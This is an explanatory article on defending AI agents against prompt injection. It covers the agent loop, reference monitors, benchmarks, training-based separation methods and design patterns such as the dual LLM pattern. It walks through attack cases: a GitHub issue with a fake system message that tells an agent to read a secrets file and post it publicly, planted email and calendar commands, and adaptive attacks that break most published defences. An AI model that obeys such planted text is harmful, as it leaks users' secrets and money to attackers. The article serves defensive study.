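# Least privilege, zero trust for ingested data, and instruction–data separation in AI systems

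## Why an AI agent may obey text it was only asked to read

Instruction–data separation, zero trust for ingested data and least privilege are three principles for designing AI agents that have to read material strangers can write. The term "agent" has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, offers a working one: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. In practice, an agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software that lets it call tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, open a file or send a payment, and act on the results. Agents manage inboxes, browse the web and edit code, and in doing so they read emails, pages and files from people their users have never met. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can plant a command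 in it, and the model may carry it out.

Instruction–data separation means that content supplied as data cannot determine what the system does. Zero trust means that the system trusts nothing on the basis of where it sits or how it arrived, and every use of a piece of content needs its own justification and check. Least privilege means that each component holds only the permissions its present task needs. An agent needs these protections because of the way its loop feeds text to the model.

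### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt, which is a list of items. Each message in the list has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages. General instructions and descriptions of the available tools come near the top of the prompt, then notes on the machine and the permissions in force, and finally the user's request. The provider's server arranges the list into one text and converts it to tokens, which are integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates more tokens from that sequence, and the software turns them back into text.

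The model outputs either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software run a named function with given arguments. The model can only emit text, so the software must open any file the model needs. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model requests a shell command that prints the file. The software runs the command, appends both the request and the file's contents to the prompt, and queries the model again. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it produces a message to the user.

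A model's context is everything it receives at one step. Each new prompt in Codex contains the whole previous prompt followed by the latest material, so a sentence from a file read at the third step is normally still there at the thirtieth. (When the context grows too long, the software replaces it with a condensed version.) A planted command can therefore influence the model at many later steps, including ones unrelated to the file it came from.

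### Why a label on the text does not settle the matter

Developers use special tags in the token sequence to mark where each piece of text came from, such as the user or a tool, and train models to give some sources more authority than others. A system prompt outranks a user, and the model should treat a tool result as information, not as a command. But the tags are part of the same sequence as the text they enclose, and whether they work depends on what the model learned in training. A database can keep a query separate from the values a customer types into it because queries have a grammar that a parser can apply. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

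Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role tags affect the way several models internally represent text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to predict the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tag's effect on the activations. The researchers then ran it on real conversations. In one about gardening, the classifier assigned the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation relabelled as user text.

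The same thing happened with text in the style of a user's request, which is the case that matters for agents. Across four models and 200 conversations, such text still registered as user text at 76–88% after the researchers relabelled it as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the planted command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most.

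This is good evidence that wording can override labels, at least in the models tested, which had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. But models do not obey every command they come across. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues hid a plain command to upload a secrets file in a web page that the agent had to summarise. Most models obeyed it in 0–2% of trials, and the weakest in 26%. A model might refuse because it recognises the page as outside material, in which case it should also resist new kinds of attack. Or it might refuse because it recognises the command as similar to attacks in its training data, in which case a new phrasing may get through. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely on the similarity. Whether that holds for larger models than they probed is an open question.

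### Prompt injection and the usual threat model

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. In direct injection, the person using the system types the malicious text, usually to get round the developer's rules. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads while working, and the user is generally the victim. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the sender. Prompt injection predates agents, but it is more dangerous in an agent, which can leak a record or move money, than in a chatbot, which produces bad text.

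A worked case comes from Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The agent in it sorts incoming reports for a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code and where outsiders report faults by opening an "issue". It has four tools:

| Tool | Ordinary purpose |
|---|---|
| `read_issue` | fetch the text of a report |
| `post_comment` | reply to the report |
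| `read_file` | look up source code to quote in a reply |
| `write_file` | correct obvious typos |

An attacker opens a public issue, most of which is a believable complaint that the software no longer builds on a Mac. The last paragraph is made to look like an official system message and tells the agent to fetch a file of passwords and keys and publish the contents as a reply. A person would see a bug report with an odd footer, but the model receives one continuous string inside a tool result, with no difference in syntax between the complaint and the command.

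If the model follows the instruction, it calls `read_file`, the software adds the secrets to the context, and the model's next call posts them in a public comment. Both calls use tools the developer meant the agent to have. Microsoft acknowledges that modern models are good at resisting obvious attempts like this, but a single failure is enough to expose the secrets.

The attacker in this example fits what Narisetty and colleagues describe as the field's standard threat model. The assets to protect are consequential actions (tool calls that change something, spend something or send information out) and any private data the agent can reach. The system prompt and the user's own words are trusted, and everything else is untrusted, including web pages, files, tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents. The attacker writes the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows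 how the system and its defences work, and can try again with improved text, but does not control the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules.

A threat model in which the user's words are trusted is a simplification. When a user pastes in a stranger's text, the text reaches the agent with the user's own authority, and a defence that relies on this model will not flag it as untrusted.

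*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program it runs. It makes no assumption about how well the model resists manipulation. The same limits should hold whether a forbidden action began with a planted command, a mistake or a flaw in the model's objectives. On this view, a forbidden action that the system blocks before it happens is not a security violation. The triage agent's model could be completely fooled and the system would still be secure, provided something other than the model blocked the requested comment.

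### The reference monitor

Computer security has called that something a reference monitor since Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so it had to defend against a malicious user who had a legitimate login and could run programs on the machine. The reference monitor that Anderson and his panel proposed checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list can be a matrix *M*, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). The monitor allows subject *s* to perform operation *r* on object *o* only if *r* appears in the cell *M*[*s*, *o*].

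The panel required the mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for analysts to test completely. It showed that a Honeywell system of the time fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended this check. Counting the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because the monitor and its supporting software would then have run to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

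In an agent, a reference monitor naturally belongs between the tool call and the function it would run. When the model requests to post a comment, for example, the monitor checks the request against its rule, and the software either runs the function or refuses. Text the model has read cannot override the rule, as long as the model cannot change it.

Complete mediation is the requirement that no protected action can bypass the monitor. Developers can easily break it by accident. If the triage agent's developer later added a tool for fetching web addresses and left it unchecked, the model could send out a secret as part of an address, even if the check on comments were perfect.

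A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system". For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor, but leaves out the model and most tools. Designers want this base to be small because, under Anderson's requirements, any program exempt from the monitor's checks becomes part of the security apparatus, and someone has to verify it too.

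A monitor enforces whatever rule it has, even a bad one. The triage agent's job is to post comments, so a rule that simply permits comments allows both a helpful reply and a leaked password. Microsoft's own solution is to label each piece of text, so that the rule can take account of where the text came from and who may see it. Writing the rule is also harder for an agent than for a conventional program. A conventional program does a fixed set of things, so its permissions can be fixed too, but an agent's job changes with each plain-English request. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, establishing that a formal policy captures what such a request intended is still a research problem.

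### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Much of the evidence on these designs comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings, each with working tools, invented data and ordinary tasks for an agent, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. It also includes attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and marks the places in emails, files and web pages where an outsider could plausibly plant text. The security cases pair every task with every attacker goal in the same setting.

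| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Fixed code decides each result by checking the state of the simulated world afterwards, for instance whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

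The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Task completion, or utility in the benchmark's terms, is measured both as the share of user tasks the agent solves without an attack and as the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects.

An attack success rate means little without a task completion rate, because no attack succeeds against an agent that does nothing. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports this problem in tests of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. No attack succeeded under the default instructions, but the agent had often put off financial actions whose details were unclear. The test became informative only after the experimenters told the agent to act without asking for clarification. Incompetence can also lower the attack success rate. In the original 2024 runs, more capable models tended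 to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

Choosing which attacks to test is a harder problem. It is very easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack and nothing else. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore intended AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence and work against it. Many evaluations still use stock attacks. *Heads of Security* (2026), for example, tests its defence on AgentDojo with one of the benchmark's ready-made injections. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that attackers can succeed with fixed templates on most benchmark tasks, so a defence can score well through crude refusals. Newer test sets are meant to be more demanding. *AutoDojo* (2026)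 is a generative benchmark, and its evaluation also covers AgentDyn, a separate set of 560 attack cases in coding, shopping and everyday tasks.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Those defences worked on the model or on the text it reads, but a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence for any kind of defence, including a reference monitor.

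Published attack success rates often refer to a single attempt, but a stranger can open as many issues as he likes. Narisetty and colleagues cite success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, in coding tasks. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − 0.953<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures are lower, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

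## Separating instructions from data inside the model

The most direct remedy for prompt injection would be a model that reads external text without ever acting on commands in it. Researchers have been trying to build one since at least 2024, using better prompts, special training and changes to how a model encodes its input. To judge these attempts, they need a measure of how well a model separates instructions from data.

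### A measure of separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a language model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction argument and a data argument. Its output is a probability distribution over possible replies. They take a task *s*, a piece of data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short instruction unrelated to the task. If the probe sits with the task, the model should carry it out. If the same probe sits in the data, the model should merely process it, for example by translating it along with the rest. The separation score is the average difference between the model's behaviour in the two cases:

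sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

The plus sign joins two pieces of text, *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and E averages over a chosen distribution of tasks, data and probes. A model that pasted its two arguments together would behave the same way whichever argument contained the probe, so it would score zero.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly for a real model because there are too many possible replies, so Zverev and colleagues estimate it with a "witness", a word that is very likely to appear in the reply if the model carries out the probe and very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one test, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a disappointing product launch, and the passage ends with a question asking what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder". The empirical score is based on the cases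 in which the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions, and it is the share of those cases in which the witness does not appear when the probe is in the data. A separate utility score is the share of all cases in which the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions.

Their dataset, SEP, has 9,160 such cases. The nine models they tested scored between 13.3% and 73.2% when the instructions were in the system prompt and the data was in the user prompt. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. Zverev and colleagues suspect that stronger models are better at doing two tasks at once, and so tend to do both. A prompt that told GPT-4 which block of text to obey raised its score to 95.3%. However, GPT-4 had helped to generate the dataset, and it still wrongly carried out hundreds of probes. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) raised the average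 score for seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

These models are now several generations old, and the definition is still more useful than their scores. One limitation is that the definition averages over probes drawn at random from a dataset, while an attacker looks for one that works. A model could therefore have a very high separation score and still be easy to attack.

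But the measure also captures failures that involve no attacker. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an email assistant whose only task was to summarise some messages. In one message, a colleague named Daniel asked the recipient to reply with the subject line "Confirm", and the model, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3, sent the reply.

### Memory protection and database queries

Older technologies had the same problem and largely solved it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to early payphones, which sent control signals down the same line as the caller's voice. Callers could get free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into the handset, and a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce that tone. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel.

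Researchers who propose separating instructions from data inside an AI model have two precedents in mind, one of which is computer memory. A running program keeps both its code and its data in memory, and in a buffer overflow attack, an outsider sends data that the processor ends up running as code. On modern hardware, the operating system can mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Incoming data goes into a writable region, and the processor will not run anything stored there. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges, attackers can still sometimes string together pieces of code already in the executable region, but the rule remains a foundation of systems security.

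The other model is the parameterised database query, also known as a prepared statement. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting the name a customer types into a command in SQL, the standard database language. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. With a parameterised query, the developer first sends the database a template with a gap for the name. The database parses the template and determines which operations to perform before it receives the name. If a customer types a command to delete every order, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their name.

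In both cases, the system decides the role of each piece of content without looking at the content, and a mechanism that does not interpret the content enforces the decision. Language models have no such mechanism. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this makes the comparison with databases dangerous, because it could lead developers to expect a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. A database engine executes instructions, whereas a model only predicts the next token. He prefers to describe a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf.

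A grammar for natural language would not help much, because a sentence's form does not determine whether it is a command to the agent. "Please send your invoice by Friday" is an imperative, but an agent summarising the email should only report it. "Finance is still waiting for the invoice" is not an imperative, but it might still lead an assistant to send one. The right response also depends on the agent's job. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* that a security agent may have good reason to analyse a malicious prompt that a travel-planning agent should never act on.

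*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible for models that represent instructions and data in the same vector space without enforcing a separation between them. An imperfect defence can still stop nearly all attacks, so the proof does not imply that attacks on these models will often succeed. The result applies only to models with this architecture, so it could be read as an argument for building models differently.

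### Marking the external text

The easiest methods to add to an existing agent change only the prompt. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, marks or transforms external text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the external text, at the end of the context.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices but not a hard security boundary. The role-tag experiments by Ye and colleagues support this, since wording often had more influence than the tags.

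### Training the model to respect the marks

StruQ was an early attempt to give a model something like a parameterised query. The developer's software passes the instruction and the data separately to a front end, a small program that assembles the model's input. The front end surrounds each part with delimiters made from reserved tokens. It also deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of these tokens, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one delimiter can create another. An outsider therefore cannot forge the boundary between the two parts.

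The model then has to learn what the boundary means. Chen and colleagues started with a standard set of training examples, each containing an instruction, a good answer and usually some data. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they inserted a second instruction into any data and kept the original answer as the target. A model trained on these examples should learn to ignore instructions in the data.

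StruQ was tested on two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral, by checking whether an injection could make the model print a particular word. It cut the success rate of handwritten attacks from as high as 96% to at most 2%, with little or no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Automated attacks that tailor the injection to each case did much better. The strongest still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama and 56% against Mistral, down from 97% and 99%.

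StruQ thus reproduces only half of the database fix. Its front end is ordinary code that reliably prevents attackers from using the delimiters. But while a database never runs a parameter as a command, a StruQ model has only a learned tendency to ignore instructions in the data, and training on one set of examples does not guarantee how it will behave on others.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), by a team that overlaps with StruQ's, attributes part of this weakness to the training objective. StruQ minimises −log *p*(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*), where *x* is an input containing an injection and *y*<sub>w</sub> is the desired answer. This raises the probability of the right answer without showing the model what a wrong one looks like. In a classifier with a handful of possible outputs, making one more likely makes the others less likely. A language model has so many possible outputs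 that making the right answer more likely need not make a particular wrong one much less likely.

SecAlign therefore trains on triples, which add an undesirable answer *y*<sub>l</sub> that obeys the injection. It teaches the model to prefer *y*<sub>w</sub> to *y*<sub>l</sub> through preference optimisation, which developers already use to make models favour answers that people like. No human has to judge the answers, because the way each example is built determines which one is secure. In the original tests, handwritten attacks never succeeded, and optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, at least a fourfold improvement on StruQ. Some of the team later used an improved version to build Meta SecAlign, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters.

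Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It extends the idea to more than two kinds of text by training the model to prioritise system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool output. Chen and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of StruQ and note that OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. The ranked roles in today's agent loops follow the same pattern.

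The instruction hierarchy's early results were mixed. Narisetty and colleagues report that existing attacks, not tailored to the defence, succeeded against GPT-4o mini 68% and 75% of the time on two benchmarks. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a review by the software company Red Hat, reports that the hierarchy's success rate as a defence was around 95% on the best test and as low as 72% on others. The review also objects that the model's trainers fix the levels and the rules for ranking them, when the people building an agent are better placed to know how much to trust each of its sources.

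### Encoding instructions and data differently

In an ordinary model, the word "delete" starts as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email. The network has to infer its source from the surrounding tokens. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this first step so that each token is marked as instruction or data from the start.

A model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of *d* numbers. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged and replaces each data token's embedding *v* with *Rv*, where *R* is a fixed rotation that adds no parameters to the model. The rotation splits the numbers into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). This preserves the vector's length, and the new vector is at right angles to the old one because each pair contributes −*ab* + *ab* = 0 to their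 dot product. The surrounding software determines which tokens to rotate, for instance by treating every email as data, and the email's contents cannot affect this.

The network still has to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of which contained attacks. Separation scores on SEP rose by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models trained with delimiters and an explanatory prompt, mostly with little change in utility. Average attack success rates also fell on four tests of indirect injection:

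| Test | Delimiters and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks, in distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, out of distribution | 45% | 36% |

The results differed greatly between models. On the in-distribution StruQ attacks, the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

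There is good evidence that the rotation itself causes the improvement. Removing the rotation from only the words of an injected probe made the model carry out the probe almost twice as often. An earlier design, instructional segment embedding, adds a learned vector to each data token instead of rotating it. It did little better than delimiters on the indirect tests. A simple classifier could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the input of both designs, but in the later layers the older design lost most of its advantage over an ordinary model.

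Even so, a model can still represent a token as an instruction when the token is clearly marked as data. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zverev and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to "this is an instruction". This direction was active on 39% of the tokens in injected probes in the ordinary version and 15% in the ASIDE version. The rotation therefore reduced but did not eliminate the effect that Ye and colleagues observed. The experiments also used fixed attacks and single exchanges, so they do not show how ASIDE would perform in a long agent loop against an attacker who knew about the rotation.

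Newer designs mark or control the text in other ways. *Heads of Security* adds learned gates to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of its context. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) annotates text without extra tokens or steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activations.

### Results against adaptive attacks

Most of the low success rates above come from attacks that existed before the defence did. Four of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked in *The Attacker Moves Second* try to make the model itself separate instructions from data:

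| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| StruQ | at most 2% (handwritten) | every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The StruQ figures are for attacks that make a model print a set phrase, while the others are for attacks that hijack an agent in AgentDojo, so the rows cannot be used to rank the defences. Detectors, which are separate models that screen text for injections, also did badly. Three of the four tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

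People did even better than the automated methods. More than 500 participants in the team's public competition together succeeded in every scenario of a subset on which an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues cite two further studies with similar results. In one, adaptive attacks on SecAlign succeeded 88% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another. In the other, attacks that exploited knowledge of the model's architecture succeeded up to 85–95% of the time against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor.

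These results seem to reflect more than a few weak designs, since the defences used quite different methods and almost all of them failed under serious attack. But Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their results also predate the newest designs, and some kinds of agent have had less adaptive testing than others. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes such testing as still limited in scope for agents that browse the web.

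Commercial models are also vulnerable. Attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 rose over repeated attempts, and Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Data that the agent should follow

Even a model with perfect separation would not always do what its user wanted. Suppose a user tells an agent to work through the to-do list in a shared file. The list reaches the model as a tool result, which makes it data, but the user wants the agent to carry out the tasks on the list.

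In this case, an agent that does as it was told will answer the question about crows whether it appears in the user's request or in the list. Its behaviour is the same wherever the probe is, so the formal measure gives it a score of zero for separation even though it made no mistake. The measure makes sense only for tasks in which the data is passive, such as summarising or translating a document.

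Agents often have tasks that require them to follow instructions found in data. To use an unfamiliar online service, an agent reads the documentation for its API (the interface through which programs communicate with the service), and that documentation is largely instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives this example, along with following links on a web page, and concludes that a ban on following anything in the data would be too restrictive. A more useful policy would have to identify the new instructions in the data and decide which of them the agent should follow.

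Web browsers have a version of this problem, since a page can load scripts from other sites while it is open. The site's owner can specify which sources are acceptable, and the browser can confine embedded content to a restricted frame. An agent usually has nobody to specify acceptable sources, because its user gives it a vague request and expects it to discover the details. The origin of an instruction in the context is also hard to establish. Inside the model, the closest equivalent of a restricted frame is the instruction hierarchy, which works only some of the time.

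The "skills" that people install in some agents make this separation especially difficult. A skill is a written description of how to do a job, sometimes with programs attached, that the agent is supposed to follow. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and three similar systems. Marketplaces for OpenClaw offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. Their security guidance was usually in text files too, so it worked only as long as the model followed it and later text did not override it.

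Separation also doesn't protect against data that does harm without containing any instructions. If a fraudster changes the account number on an invoice, an agent asked to pay it will do what its user asked and send the money to the wrong account, even if the model ignores every command in the invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about tool arguments in general.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* proposes that a model should be able to learn from untrusted content without letting it change the agent's goals, permissions or rules for using tools. This is a better target than ignoring all instructions in data. The documentation could still tell the agent how to format a request, but could not authorise it to include the user's files. The false account number would still get through, since it doesn't change the agent's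 goals, permissions or rules.

### How much training is still worth

Defenders of model-level training can accept all of this and still argue that such training prevents many attacks. Narisetty and colleagues agree that some of these defences keep the success rate of ordinary attacks low. They think the evidence shows that training offers no guarantee, not that it always fails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also concedes that defences in the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness.

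A low success rate can also give operators time to detect an attack. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an injection before it works, and recommends that organisations log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack in its early stages. If an attacker needs dozens of attempts and the operator notices after five, the chance of success within a hundred attempts matters much less.

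This works only if the operator can see the failed attempts. An attacker who can download the same model, or pay for access to it, can practise elsewhere and send only the version that works. Attackers can also spread their attempts across thousands of users, so that no user receives more than one or two. At Claude Opus 4.5's single-attempt success rate of 4.7%, a message sent to 10,000 similar agents would succeed against about 470.

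Training is therefore worthwhile for any agent that reads outside text, and it probably helps most against careless or opportunistic attackers. But it is a poor basis for deciding what an agent may safely do. An agent that drafts replies for a person to check can tolerate an occasional failure, whereas one that can move money or publish private files may not be able to tolerate any. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

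## Separating instructions from data in the software around the model

Another way to reduce the risk is to change the software around the model rather than the model itself. This software determines which text enters the model's context and which tools the model can call. Designers can therefore limit the damage even if they assume that a planted command will fool any model that reads it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The rule also covers what the agent writes, since a link in a reply can carry private data to an attacker when the user clicks it.

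Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, states the rule's assumption more bluntly. He treats everything a model writes after an attacker's text reaches it, including its tool calls, as under the attacker's control.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current models. They propose six design patterns for agents with narrower jobs. In one of their examples, an assistant has access to a user's email and calendar, and the user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Anyone who can send the user a calendar invitation can put text into that schedule, such as a command to forward the user's recent emails to a stranger.

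### Choosing the actions before reading

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates the user's request into one of several actions that the developer wrote in advance, and it never receives the results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. The schedule request would require an action that emails the day's calendar to a chosen contact. The model would pick the action and the contact, and ordinary code would copy the calendar into the email. The attacker's invitation would appear in the email as another entry, but no model would have read it. The drawback is that the assistant can only do what its developer anticipated, and it cannot tidy up the schedule before sending it.

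The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model write a new list of actions for each request, as long as it does so before it reads any untrusted text. The plan for the schedule has two calls:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

A model sees the calendar when it fills in the blank, but the software runs only the calls in the plan, so the invitation cannot add a second email or change the recipient. It can still change the body of the email, for example by getting the model to leave out a meeting or to ask the boss, from the user's own address, to approve a payment.

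The protection depends on how much of each call the plan specifies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only `find` and `mv`, the commands for searching for files and moving them. If the plan leaves open which files to move and where, a planted instruction could still make the assistant move sensitive files to a public network drive. In the schedule example, the recipient is safe because the address is in the plan. If the user had only said "my boss", and the assistant had looked for the address in old emails, an attacker might have been able to supply it. *PlanGuard* (2026) reports the same problem with the request "Pay the bill in the email". Its planner can confirm that the user wanted to make a payment, but it has nothing to check the details against.

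### Isolating the model that reads

The map-reduce pattern is named after a method of distributed computing that processes pieces of data separately and then combines the results. The software gives each untrusted item to a separate model, which has no harmful tools and can return only a restricted kind of answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers yes or no on whether it is an invoice, and another model then sends the files identified as invoices. An attacker can get a malicious file classified as an invoice, but that file cannot affect how the agent treats any other file.

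For the schedule, a separate model could decide whether each calendar entry is a work appointment. An attacker could get a hostile invitation onto the list but could not use it to remove a real meeting.

This pattern works only if the answers are too restricted to carry a command. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting outside documentation into a strict format in which, for instance, function names are limited to 30 characters. Willison wonders whether even that is safe, because an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which refers to a command that deletes files.

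Map-reduce is a special case of the dual LLM pattern, which Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed two years earlier. The pattern has three components:

- **The privileged model** receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. It never sees untrusted text.
- **The quarantined model** reads untrusted text and has no tools. The designer assumes that it could start working for an attacker at any time.
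- **The controller** is an ordinary program. It runs the tools, stores the results and decides which text each model receives.

The privileged model can direct work on text it has not seen because the controller stores each piece of text as a variable and tells the model only the variable's name. The schedule request would go as follows:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
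2. The privileged model requests today's calendar and assigns the result to `$VAR1`.
3. The controller reads the calendar, stores the text under that name and reports only that it has finished.
4. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to turn `$VAR1` into a tidy list.
5. The controller replaces the name with the calendar text, sends this prompt to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
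6. The privileged model requests an email to John Doe with `$VAR2` as its body.
7. The controller inserts the stored text and sends the email.

Programmers call this passing a value by reference. The command in the invitation reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. Willison allows one exception to the rule that the privileged model sees only names. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

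An attacker can still control what the quarantined model writes in `$VAR2`. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models agents of this kind formally and uses computer-checked proofs to determine what they can leak. In the paper's model of the dual LLM pattern, an injection can only corrupt an answer that the plan then uses; it cannot add a tool call.

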